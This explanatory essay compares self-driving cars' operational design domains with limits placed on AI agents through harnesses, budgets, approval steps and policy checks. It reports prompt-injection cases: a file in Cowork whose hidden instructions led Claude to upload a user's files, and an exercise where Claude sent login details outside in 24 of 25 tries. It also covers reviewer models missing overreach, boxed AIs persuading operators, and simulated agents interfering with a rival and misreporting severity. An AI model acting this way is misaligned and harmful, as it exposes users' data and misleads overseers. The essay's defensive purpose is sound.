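# Operating envelopes for general-purpose AI agents: limiting where a model acts without limiting what it can do

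## What does a self-driving car's operational design domain promise?

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can attempt a very wide range of tasks, most of which nobody has tested individually. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to software that lets it act, by running code, sending messages or changing records. An organisation can limit the data its agent reads, the tools it uses, the actions it takes, the money it spends and the hours it runs. Together, these limits form the agent's operating envelope, which restricts where the model can use its abilities without removing any of them.

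A self-driving car's operational design domain is the set of conditions, made up of roads, speeds, weather and area, in which its manufacturer says the car drives itself. The domain comes with a standard of driving and evidence that the car meets it, so there is some basis for reading it as a sign that the car works well within those limits. Together, the conditions, standard and evidence form a competence claim, which is a claim, backed by evidence, that a system performs a task to a stated standard in stated conditions. People may be too quick to read an agent's operating envelope the same way because its limits look similar.

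### Two definitions

For years, section 227.02(j) of Title 13 of the California Code of Regulations defined the operational design domain as the domain in which an automated function or system "is designed to properly operate". The robotaxi company Waymo quotes this definition in its *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), a filing with a state regulator. The definition also listed geographic area, type of road, speed range and environmental conditions such as weather and daylight, and allowed for other constraints. *ODD description elements* (2022), from the French government's transport directorate, DGITM, traces this wording to the US Department of Transportation in 2016.

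The other common definition comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard in which the engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into levels. It defines the domain as the operating conditions under which a system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". In April 2026 California adopted nearly the same wording, now in section 227.02(mm). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explained in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) that it wanted its terms to match SAE's. The adopted text drops the word "geographic" from the DMV's draft, but its list of conditions is open-ended, and manufacturers must still declare any limits by location.

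Both definitions describe the conditions the maker designed the car for, but not how well it drives in them or whether it stays within them. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) criticises the SAE standard for not relating the design domain to the conditions the car actually operates in. California's deployment rules, in the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, partly address this. A manufacturer must certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside the domain, and must describe how a car reacts if it ends up outside it anyway.

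### Waymo's domain in California

On 28 January 2026, Waymo sent its filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees its paid passenger service, and attached the domain that the DMV had approved the previous November. The domain covers freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at every speed limit and every hour of the day, in all rain and fog. The only weather condition Waymo rules out for driverless operation is widespread snow or ice on the roadway.

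So on most days, the main limit is the map. The approved area covers parts of Northern and Southern California, with Sacramento and San Diego among the additions, and Waymo validates its system in each new area before running driverless cars there. The company can also tighten the limits on its own, for some or all of its cars, at certain times of day, around certain road features or in certain weather. The domain in force at any given time may therefore be smaller than the one on file.

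Domains can be far narrower than this. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's Personal Pilot, which lets the driver look away from the road. It operates only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 kilometres an hour.

Waymo also has to account for weather that worsens during a trip. Its filing states that the driving system can then reach a minimal risk condition. The California DMV's earlier *Adopted Regulatory Text* described this as a low-risk operating condition that the car resorts to automatically when its driving system fails or when a human driver does not take over on request. In 2026, the DMV's *Order to Adopt* defined it more concretely as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

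A minimal risk condition reduces risk but does not eliminate it. As driverless cars became more common in 2021 and 2022, the California DMV received reports of cars that had stopped in the road and remained there. Some started moving again with help from a remote assistant, and staff had to retrieve others. The 2026 rules call such a stop in an active travel lane a "vehicle immobilization" and require companies to report it. A stopped car blocks traffic and other vehicles can hit it, so the safety calculation should include the risks of the fallback.

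### Conditions, standard, evidence

The list of roads and weather is only the part of the promise that the public sees. California requires the rest in its permit process. The standard of performance comes from the safety case, a structured argument the manufacturer must make to the DMV that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. As evidence, the manufacturer tests the car under controlled conditions that simulate the domain, and then on public roads. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), an ordinary-sized car needs 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before commercial deployment, driven throughout the intended domain. The application also includes records of collisions and hard braking.

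The conditions, the evidence and the standard depend on one another. A regulator could learn little about freeway driving in fog from fifty thousand miles on dry city streets, so the conditions determine which evidence counts. Without a standard, nobody could tell whether there were too many recorded collisions.

The California DMV acknowledges in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that "no single overarching safety standard exists" for automated driving. It asks manufacturers to set out the methods and standards they used, and it may consult outside experts. Two companies can therefore hold permits for the same streets based on rather different arguments.

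There is a common way to join the parts in a single number, though. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, start from scenarios, which are descriptions of situations a car might meet: another car cuts in, a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The risk of the driving system is then a total over every scenario in the domain. Written as a sum, with D for the domain and s for a scenario, it is

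$$R = \sum_{s \in D} f(s)\, p(s)\, h(s)$$

where f(s) is how often the scenario occurs, p(s) is the probability of a crash when it does, and h(s) is the severity of that crash. Car-safety engineers call f(s) "exposure". In their usage the word means the frequency of a situation, and has nothing to do with what a system is able to touch or affect. Strictly the total is an integral, since a car can cut in at eight metres or at eight and a half. The frequencies come from recordings of vehicles over many kilometres of ordinary driving. Simulations supply the crash probabilities and the likely injuries.

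A rare scenario can add more to the sum than a common one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on a motorway another car cuts in sharply once every 1,000 kilometres, that this ends in a crash one time in a million, and that the crash scores 0.1 on a severity scale where 1 is a death. This scenario adds 10⁻¹⁰ to the risk per kilometre. Now suppose that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van at night once every 100,000 kilometres, that the car hits the person one time in 1,000, and that the severity is 0.5. This adds 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is fifty times as much, even though the event is a hundred times rarer.

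When a company excludes snow from the domain, every snow scenario drops out of the formula's sum, and the company no longer needs to know how its car would handle snow. This works only if the car detects the snow and stops, and that stop then becomes a scenario in the sum.

### How low the risk must be

Engineers usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Werling and colleagues add that in probabilistic analysis risk often means expected harm, which R measures, so judging safety then requires deciding how much expected harm is unreasonable.

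*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) compares how European rules define "unreasonable" risk. Both the EU's implementing regulation 2022/1426, which covers highly automated vehicles, and UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, treat risk as unreasonable when it is higher for the people in the vehicle and other road users than with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". This relative standard allows for some crashes. The UN regulation requires that the system cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, which implies that others will happen.

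The EU regulation makes its acceptance criteria specific to the system's operational design domain, while the UN regulation, as Nolte and colleagues point out, contains no such reference. The difference matters for the BMW in its traffic jam. Cars crawling along a motorway in one direction rarely kill anyone, so comparing the system with all human driving, including on country roads at night, would make it look much better than it should. The fair comparison is with a careful driver in the same jam, and only a criterion tied to the domain requires it.

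The careful-driver standard is clear in law but harder to measure. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a method in which expert assessors ride along and record their opinion of how well a person drives, and researchers then fit formulas to what the experts accept. So far it is a proof of concept that covers only keeping distance from the car ahead on a motorway. They write that it would need significant scaling up to cover the variety of scenarios and Europe's driving cultures.

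### No list exhausts the road

The sum runs over the scenarios in the domain, so someone has to identify them. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Frank Fratrik made the best-known attempt to list what a validation effort should consider. Their 2019 paper, *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, groups the factors into operating conditions, objects and events, the car's own maneuvers, and faults.

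The entries are things that human drivers deal with and never think to mention, such as blue stop signs, traffic rules that apply only during a hurricane evacuation, street dining, funeral processions, a bouncing drink can that a sensor mistakes for an obstacle, and chairs that people put out to reserve parking spaces. The list runs for several pages, and Koopman and Fratrik call it "almost certainly incomplete".

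Koopman and Fratrik argue that, in principle, a developer must deal with every combination of entries across the four categories, either by excluding it from the intended operation or by making sure the car handles it. Fifty entries in each category would produce 6.25 million combinations, and some combinations are dangerous even though each ingredient is harmless alone. Developers can't dismiss a combination as too rare to matter, since a large fleet will keep encountering rare events. Waymo reported more than 450,000 driverless trips a week in its January filing. At that volume, an event that occurs once in a million trips would happen about every two weeks.

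This matters most for domains like Waymo's, which has so few exclusions that nearly everything that can happen on a Californian road falls inside it. The formula also can't be used to find missing scenarios, because a scenario that nobody thought of adds nothing to the calculated R, even if it adds a lot to the real R.

Engineers generally don't dispute this. Op den Camp and de Gelder themselves call the number of possible scenarios "virtually infinite", and Nolte and colleagues write that automated vehicles operate in a practically open world, where developers can reduce risk to a tolerable level but never remove it. A car cautious enough to remove it would hardly move. So engineers give up on listing every scenario and try to keep the unlisted remainder small.

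Developers can choose a smaller domain, as Koopman and Fratrik recommend, and skip much of the list, provided the vehicle can detect when it has left that domain. They can also pool experience. Two European research projects, SUNRISE and SYNERGIES, are linking scenario databases from different countries and organisations so that a developer can search them as one. SYNERGIES is also working on measures of how much of a domain the collected scenarios cover. After release, monitoring the cars in service should catch part of what the databases missed.

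The BMW framework instead uses knowledge of how the car is built to get more out of limited data. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar, which brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero times, once and twice, respectively. Their estimated miss rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002, because the method gives even a sensor that has not failed yet a rate above zero. The car fails only if at least two sensors miss together, which works out at about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching that figure by testing the car as a black box would take around 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

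The saving depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently, but dense fog can degrade a camera and a lidar at once. The full framework has a separate step for dependent performance. Still, the calculation covers pedestrians, a known hazard, and gives no estimate for hazards nobody has identified.

The reply ultimately rests on features of driving itself. A car has one task, its failures mostly end in collisions that anyone can recognise and count, and it can usually slow down and stop when it does not understand what it sees. A funeral procession that no engineer foresaw is still a line of vehicles to avoid hitting. This is why it can be reasonable to claim competence over an incomplete list for a car, and why regulators accept such a claim alongside continuing reports. California now collects data on system failures, immobilizations and hard braking for as long as the cars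 are on the road.

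## What does an operating envelope around an AI agent restrict?

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to answer customers' messages. In each conversation, the agent can read only that customer's orders, write replies, and issue refunds totaling up to $200. It handles 1,000 conversations a day. The general-purpose model behind the agent could also draft a contract, write software or explain a tax form, and other companies use it for those jobs.

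### How the agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot open an order record or move money. *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains how developers let a model request such operations. They list the available operations and the form each input must take. The model picks an operation and outputs a structured request for it. Other code, which engineers call the harness, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation.

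Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The harness combines the shop's instructions, the customer's message and a list of tools into a prompt, and the model outputs a request to look up the customer's orders. The harness checks the request, runs the lookup, adds the order record to the prompt and calls the model again. The model outputs a request for a $45 refund. The harness checks this request too, then either pays the refund or returns a refusal, which the model receives like any other result. The loop continues until the model writes a reply without a request or the harness stops it.

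Because every action goes through the harness, the shop can set limits there. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, call the harness a "digital envelope" and divide it into eight components. Only some of these restrict the agent, while others supply what the model lacks, such as memory and tools, and can change how well the agent works. In one comparison they cite, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% on 50 mobile programming tasks in one harness and 12% in another.

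The operating envelope consists of the parts of the harness that restrict the agent, plus any limits in the systems behind it, such as a cap in the shop's payment software.

### The parts of an envelope

An operating envelope first restricts the data that the agent can read. The shop's harness can fill in the logged-in customer's account number, so that the model has no way to request anyone else's orders. Otherwise, the shop would have to give the agent a password to the whole order database and trust it to look up the right person. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a model can do well on a benchmark while the harness around it grants credentials too broadly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recommends keeping credentials out of the agent's environment, so that they can't be extracted from it, whether through a careless user, an attacker or the model.

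The envelope also determines which tools the agent can call and with what inputs. The refund agent has three tools: one looks up orders, one sends replies and one pays refunds. A limit on the refund tool has to check the contents of each request. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes a system called Progent, which uses a fixed procedure to check every call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. A rule that allows any refund of $200 or less would still allow two refunds of $150, so the shop's software has to keep a running total for each conversation. ToolFence, one of the systems covered in the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), checks calls against a budget and checks where sensitive values came from. The shop could use a similar check to require that the order number in a refund request comes from its own records and not from something the customer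 typed.

The refund agent needs only the shop's own systems, but some agents need the internet, and their envelopes list the sites they may contact. Such a list can allow more than intended. An outside report showed Anthropic that files could leave Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, through an address on the approved list. The company had treated the list as a filter on destinations. It now treats each entry as permission for everything an agent can do at that address, including uploading files.

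Budgets limit how much the agent spends and how long it runs. Liu compared coding agents, general assistants and other systems in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, and found that every harness reviewed capped the number of loops. Without a cap, an agent can repeat itself and run up costs long before anyone sees an error. Time limits can also apply to single commands. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, stops any command after two minutes by default.

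Finally, the envelope can require a person's approval for some steps. The shop might send any refund above $200 to a member of staff. Claude Code has rules that forbid an action, require the user's approval for it or allow it. The software checks them in that order, so a broad prohibition overrides a narrower permission.

Approval depends on the reviewer paying attention. In Anthropic's usage data, users approved about 93% of the requests they saw, and the company says people looked less carefully at each request as the number grew. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been fine. But a staff member who would probably read five large refund requests a day probably won't read each one if a hundred arrive every hour.

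An agent can stay within all these limits and still do its job badly. Gertler and colleagues similarly point out that a coding agent that never leaves its assigned folder can still destroy the work inside it. The shop's agent could refund $150 for a kettle that works, and its envelope would not stop the payment.

### Enforced and instructed limits

The shop can set an enforced limit or an instructed limit. An enforced limit holds whatever the model outputs, as when the payment software rejects any refund that would take the conversation's total above $200. An instructed limit, such as "do not promise delivery dates" in the agent's instructions, holds only as long as the model follows it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code similarly distinguishes permission rules, which the software enforces, from written instructions, which only influence what the model attempts. The shop could also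 include the $200 limit in the agent's instructions to avoid some rejected requests, but only the payment software guarantees it.

An enforced limit covers only the operations that its check detects. A Claude Code rule that forbids a command matches the command's text, so it can miss the same program started in a different way. Anthropic tells users who need a firm boundary to use a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections available to a program however the command is worded.

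Claude Code also has a mode in which a second, separate model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic, it stops only about 83% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. This review is useful, but neither a model nor a human reviewer is an enforced limit, because whether an action gets through depends on the reviewer's judgement.

Limits on the refund agent's payments are easier to enforce than limits on the wording of its replies, because software can compare an amount with 200 but has no equally simple test for whether a sentence misleads a customer about their right to return something.

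### Could, can and tends to

The shop's manager might say that the agent "only handles refunds and order questions". This could mean that the model has no other abilities, that the agent's tools don't let it do anything else, or that it usually does nothing else. The first claim is false, and the other two need different evidence.

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, provide terms for keeping these apart. They use "affordances" for the resources and opportunities to influence the world that a system has available, such as an internet connection. They then define three sets of behaviours:

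- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it currently has.
- Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from where it is.

A model that can browse the web but has no internet connection has an absolute capability to browse, but not a contextual one. Six-digit addition is a reachable capability for a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers itself but can use a web browser to find a calculator online.

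Propensities, a system's tendencies to do one thing rather than another, are separate from all three. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, which usually refused requests for harmful content, although users who got around its training showed that it could produce such content.

The absolute capabilities of the model behind the shop's agent include drafting contracts and programming. Its contextual capabilities are looking up one customer's orders, sending text to that customer and paying out up to $200. Its reachable capabilities are harder to list because people read what it writes. A reply could persuade a customer to reveal a card number, and a note could persuade a supervisor to approve a $900 refund. A model's reach is the set of outcomes it can bring about with a given set of permissions. Reach depends on the model as well as the permissions, since a more persuasive model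 could achieve more through the same reply box.

Sharkey and colleagues describe an extreme case, a dangerous system whose only contact with the world is a terminal for talking to researchers. If it is capable enough, it might persuade them to give it internet access, so its reachable capabilities could be large even though its contextual ones are small.

Each kind of statement also needs different evidence. Tests can show that a system has an ability, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that behavioural tests alone can't conclusively show that it lacks one. The shop can learn the agent's contextual capabilities from the harness's settings, as long as the settings work as intended. To learn what the agent tends to do, the shop would have to observe it in a representative sample of situations, and there are very many possible situations.

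In this framework, giving a system more affordances increases its contextual and reachable capabilities but not its absolute ones. Taking affordances away, as an envelope does, should therefore reduce the first two and leave absolute capabilities unchanged. But Sharkey and colleagues count prompts and searchable databases as parts of the system, because models can learn from text they are given. A model with no hacking skill might acquire some if its database contained a manual for hacking software. So the data in an envelope can affect what the system is able to do as well as what it can access, even though the model stays the same.

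### Confinement, least privilege and boxes

Computer scientists worked on limiting untrusted programs long before language models existed. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Even if the program can open only the files the customer grants it, it can still harm the customer by failing to do what its maker advertised or by passing the data to the program's owner.

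Lampson thought the first harm had no general technical solution short of certifying the program, though the customer would at least have the wrong outputs as evidence. He saw some hope for solving the second, which he named the confinement problem. Confinement can therefore support a claim about exposure, meaning what a program or an agent can touch or affect whatever it tries to do, but not a claim about competence. Lampson wrote that being confined is "not an intrinsic property of a program but a constraint" imposed when it runs.

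His rules apply quite directly to agents. A confined program must keep no memory between calls, so the shop should start each conversation without notes from earlier ones. If a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, that program must be confined too, and the same would apply to any second agent that the first one hands work to.

Lampson also worried that a program could leak private data through its legitimate outputs. For example, the program's owner has to receive a copy of the customer's bill, and the program could encode data in it. Restricting the form of bills would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. An agent's refunds could leak data in the same way. An agent that can refund any whole-cent amount from zero to $200 has 20,001 amounts to choose from, so if it had obtained another customer's data, one refund could carry about 14 bits of it. A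 free-text reply could carry far more. Lampson gave six examples of possible leaks and doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a moderately complex system. Safety engineers have the same trouble listing everything a car might meet on the road.

Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles that security engineers still use. One is least privilege, which says every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Two others that matter for envelopes are that access should require explicit permission, so anything nobody thought about stays closed, and that the system should check every access to every object.

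One of their examples resembles the shop's agent. An airline's human reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers they can name, but cannot print a list of everyone with a reservation. The airline withholds that power so that the right level of management reviews any police request for a passenger list.

Least privilege is easier to apply to a reservation clerk than to a general-purpose agent, because the airline can work out which operations the clerk's job needs. The developer of an agent that chooses its own steps may not know in advance which files or tools a task will need, and so may grant too many. The refund agent's job is narrow enough for three tools to cover it. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that concentrating on protection mechanisms alone "may lead to false confidence in the system as a whole".

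The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to advanced AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He discussed several ways to prevent harm by limiting what an AI can do, including boxing and stunting, which are easy to confuse. Boxing restricts the channels between the AI and the world. The extreme case, according to a chapter summary published by the IEET, a technology ethics institute, is an AI that receives typed questions and can answer only yes or no. Stunting weakens the AI itself, for example with slow hardware or less memory. Bostrom saw weaknesses in both. A clever AI might manipulate the people who operate the box, and a stunted AI may be too weak to be useful or still strong enough to overcome its limits.

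An operating envelope is a form of boxing. The shop keeps a model that understands complaints in dozens of languages, and restricts what the model's outputs can do. Removing the model's other abilities would be closer to stunting. The two overlap when the envelope limits data, because Bostrom also counted limiting an AI's information as stunting. He doubted that this would work reliably because a strong AI may infer a lot from very little information, according to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's guide to the chapter. The same problem applies to the refund agent to a lesser extent. It sees only one customer's orders, but those can reveal a pregnancy or a house move without mentioning either.

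## What can the envelope alone guarantee?

The shop cannot know everything its refund agent might do, but it can work out the most money the agent could pay out. The argument for such a ceiling has three premises:

- Every effect the agent has on the world passes through a channel that software checks.
- The checks are correct, so they admit only the actions the shop meant to allow.
- The actions they admit can do only a limited amount of harm.

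If all three hold, total harm has a ceiling whatever the model outputs. The model could be careless, or a stranger could have taken control of it with a cleverly worded message, and the ceiling would be the same. Let P be the set of all sequences of actions that the checks would admit in a day, and let H(a) be the harm done by a sequence a. Then

$$\text{harm in a day} \le \max_{a \in P} H(a)$$

This formula assumes that the model always does the worst thing the checks allow, so it contains no probabilities. By contrast, the formula for a self-driving car's risk multiplies frequencies by crash probabilities, which engineers have to estimate.

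### The refund agent's worst day

If all 1,000 of a day's conversations ended in a full $200 refund, the shop would lose $200,000. Limiting total refunds to $5,000 a day across all conversations would cut that worst-case loss to a fortieth, without changing the model or its instructions.

The daily cap can delay legitimate refunds. It covers 111 refunds of $45, so after a bad batch of kettles, honest customers could use it up by lunchtime and everyone else would have to wait for staff. A malicious customer could use it up with 25 full refunds. The cap also resets every morning, so the most an agent could wrongly pay out depends on how often staff check the accounts. At $5,000 a day, that is $35,000 if they check weekly and $1.8 million if nobody checks for a year.

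### Likelihood and damage

In its May 2026 account of how it contains its own agents, Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The company says training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as models become more capable and people give them more access. Its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused outright a year earlier.

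An envelope limits the damage a successful attack can do, which helps because the likelihood of success is hard to estimate. On a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in the material an agent reads, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against one Claude model. In a different kind of test, a controlled internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude a prompt that looked like a routine request for help. Among its ordinary steps, the prompt included an instruction to send confidential login details to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 tries.

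All 25 attempts used the same prompt, so they don't show how often Claude would do this in general, but they show how much the likelihood can depend on the situation. The model's safeguards judge actions by the user's intent, and here the harmful instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits outside the model would have worked, namely keeping the login details where Claude could not read them and blocking the outgoing transfer regardless of the reason for it.

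Suppose the shop believes there is a 0.1% chance each day that an attacker takes over its agent and does the most damage possible. Its expected loss is then $200 a day without the daily cap and $5 with it. If the true chance is 96%, the rate in Anthropic's exercise, the expected losses are $192,000 and $4,800. With the cap, the shop could underestimate the chance by a factor of almost a thousand and still lose no more than $5,000 a day.

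### Trusting the guard instead of the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make the general case for this approach in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They argue that testing alone can't show that a system is safe enough if its failure could kill people. If engineers know nothing else about a system, then after n hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another n hours without one is only about even. To support a rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the level airliners need, they would have to test for around 115,000 years.

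Aircraft makers get around this by understanding their designs in detail, but nobody understands the inside of a large neural network that well. So Bloomfield and Rushby trust the AI as little as possible and rely instead on a guard, a simpler component that engineers build and verify by conventional methods. The guard checks the AI's behaviour as it runs and intervenes when a check fails.

One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples is an unmanned aircraft flown by an AI, which is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can track its position, and a conventional guidance system can take over at the boundary. Neither uses AI, and they call such a system "assuredly guarded". A self-driving car is harder to guard because a guard that protects pedestrians has to locate them, which generally takes AI to interpret the sensors. If the AI driving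 the car misses a pedestrian, the guard's AI may miss the same one.

Ordinary software can check the refund agent's refunds, as it can check an aircraft's position. The agent's replies are harder to check, more like the road around a car. A car maker can gather evidence that its car drives well but struggles to build a simple guard against everything that matters. The shop is in roughly the opposite position, because it can easily guard its money but has no comparable evidence that its agent handles complaints well.

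Simple guards are also crude. A car that brakes hard whenever its radar detects something close ahead will sometimes brake unnecessarily. To make this rarer, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several guards, each for a narrow set of conditions that they call a "micro-ODD" (ODD stands for operational design domain). In dense traffic, the guard could combine forward radar with emergency braking. On a highway, it could slow the car using cameras that look further ahead and software that does not rely on AI. A detector recognises the current conditions and selects the guard. Engineers have to verify the detector too, but its task is much simpler than driving.

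The shop could do something similar by allowing $15,000 a day in the weeks after Christmas, when many people return presents, and $5,000 for the rest of the year. The date should determine the cap, because if the model decided whether it was a busy season, it would be choosing its own limit.

Bloomfield and Rushby don't think broad ethical rules can give the same assurance for a general-purpose model, because a guard has to understand the situation to apply them. For example, when someone asks a model to rewrite an essay, the guard may be unable to tell whether the person is improving their English or hiding plagiarism. They also doubt safeguards built into the model, which rely on the same picture of the situation as the rest of the model and can fail along with it.

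Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested how much the protection from an outside check depends on the model. They built 13 office and industrial tasks with 12 tools, and simulated models that were more or less susceptible to planted instructions. With only a warning in the prompt, an attacker's success rate on one attempt rose from 2% for the least susceptible model to 98% for the most susceptible. With a check outside the model that tied each action to the user's task, it rose from 0.5% to just under 8%. Even when they assumed a model that obeyed the attacker completely, the check blocked every action they had rated as severe.

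The study also tested two small real models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The larger one attempted the attacker's action in 84% of attacks, and the check let 7.7% through. These attacks were fixed in advance and did not adapt to the defence. Most of the study is simulation, but that matters less here than it usually would, because the checks were real code and the claim being tested is that the model, which was the simulated part, makes little difference to what gets past them.

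### Effects that bypass the checks

The envelope's guarantee covers only effects that pass through a check. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a gateway that sits between agents and their tools. Once a developer attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every request the policy does not allow. AWS states that this enforcement covers all tool traffic routed through the gateway. If an agent can reach a tool some other way, the guarantee does not cover that tool.

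Such gaps can be hard to see. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received several reports of weaknesses in Claude Code, its programming agent. Three of them concerned code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. When a user opened someone else's project, Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder. The question itself worked, but by then the software had already acted on some of the project's settings. Anthropic changed the software so that it waits for the user's answer before acting on those settings.

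A product's limits can also change after someone has described them. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs its code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can open only the folders the user selects. Once the user connects other services, the agent can reach beyond those folders. Anthropic also moved some add-on tools out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there and some needed to work with programs on the user's computer. It treats them like any other software the user might install.

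For the refund agent, the shop would have to list every route by which the model's output can cause something to happen. Refund requests go through the payment software. Replies go straight to customers, and the harness controls only who receives them. A note the agent leaves for staff is another route if a supervisor might act on it.

### Checks that are wrong

A check can cover the right channel and still allow the wrong things, because even a one-line rule can differ from the requirement behind it. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund tool with a limit of "$500 or less", but the rule in code allows only amounts below 500, so a customer owed exactly $500 would get nothing. This mistake is on the safe side, but nothing in the process ensures that others will be.

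The daily cap is harder to write because it depends on earlier actions. Cedar, the language of that rule, evaluates each request separately. In late July 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension whose rules can take earlier actions into account, for example by keeping a running total. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a problem that AWS itself pointed out, in which three $2,000 transfers arrive at the same moment under a $5,000 limit. If the rule adds up completed payments, the total is still zero and all three go through. If it adds up requests, it refuses the third.

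The same mistake would break the shop's ceiling. Suppose the agent has paid out $4,800 today and 30 conversations each request $200 at the same time. A rule that counts only completed payments would approve every request, bringing the day's total to $10,800 while the shop still believed it could lose no more than $5,000.

Dogwood's totals also restart with each session, and the caller supplies the session identifier, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. Per-session totals suit the shop's limit of $200 per conversation, as long as the harness assigns the identifier and the model cannot change it. A daily cap written this way would restart with every conversation, and the worst case would go back to $200,000. The shop has to put the daily cap in a system that tracks all the payments, such as the payment software.

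Rules about sequences are also harder to verify. Automated tools can analyse a set of Cedar rules mathematically, but InfoQ reports that they can't do this for rules that depend on history. AWS built Dogwood as a separate language for that reason. The rule that does the most to limit the shop's losses depends on history, so engineers can't check it as thoroughly as the Cedar rules.

Testing with only single, fixed attacks may also miss a weak check. Aljumaily and colleagues collected 33 forms of harmful request that would work if nothing stopped them. A list of permitted tools let through 27. Basic checks on the contents of each request let through 18, more careful checks let through 6, and checks tied to the user's task let through 1. The basic and careful checks did equally well against attackers who made a single fixed attempt, but when an attacker could keep trying variations, the basic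 checks failed in 85% of campaigns and the careful ones in 31%.

Anthropic found that the widely used components in its products, such as the software that runs virtual machines, held up, but its own code around them had flaws. Attackers have been probing the standard components for years. The shop could apply this lesson by paying refunds from an account that cannot be overdrawn and topping it up to $5,000 each morning. The bank would enforce the cap, so the shop would not need to keep a running total that could be wrong.

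### Harm from permitted actions

Even a perfect check only keeps the agent to its permitted actions, and those may do more harm than the developer expects. Cowork, for example, was allowed to connect to Anthropic's own service, which it needs in order to work. In a case reported by an outsider, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions. Claude followed them and uploaded other files from the folder to an account that the attacker controlled on that service. The outgoing traffic filter let the files leave because the destination was on its approved list.

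The filter had worked as Anthropic then thought it should. By letting Cowork reach Anthropic's model, the company had also allowed uploads to any customer's account. It now describes an entry on such a list as a "capability grant", because approving an address gives the agent every function available there. Cowork's filter now also checks that a request belongs to the user's own session. Calculating a worst case therefore requires knowing both which addresses are approved and every function each one offers, including any its owner adds later.

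*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) measured this kind of gap in a simulation. Two agents running the same model each had one security incident to resolve before a deadline, and they competed for a limited slot. The software let each agent change either incident, although its written assignment covered only its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs, and in 15 runs the other agent missed a deadline it could have met. Kanchi then added a guard that refused any action on the other agent's incident, and both interference and missed deadlines fell to zero. The guard was bound to stop the interference, since it refused exactly the actions that Kanchi counted, but it was not bound to prevent the missed deadlines.

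An agent could still harm the other in one way, by exaggerating the severity of its own incident to take the slot. The guard allowed this because the agent was changing only what belonged to it. With the guard in place, two other models still misreported severity in a total of three runs, without causing a missed deadline. When Kanchi replaced the guard with a second AI model as reviewer, one such misreport did make the other agent late. In another simulation, about software releases, an agent could harm its rival only by acting on the rival's work, so enforcing the assignments prevented that harm.

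The refund agent's replies pose the same problem as the exaggerated incident. Suppose it tells every customer that the shop will replace a broken kettle for free, and the shop has to honour the promise. If 1,000 customers each claim a $45 kettle, the cost is $45,000, nine times the daily cap, and none of it goes through the refund tool. The actual cost would depend on the law and on how many people claim, and no harness setting limits either.

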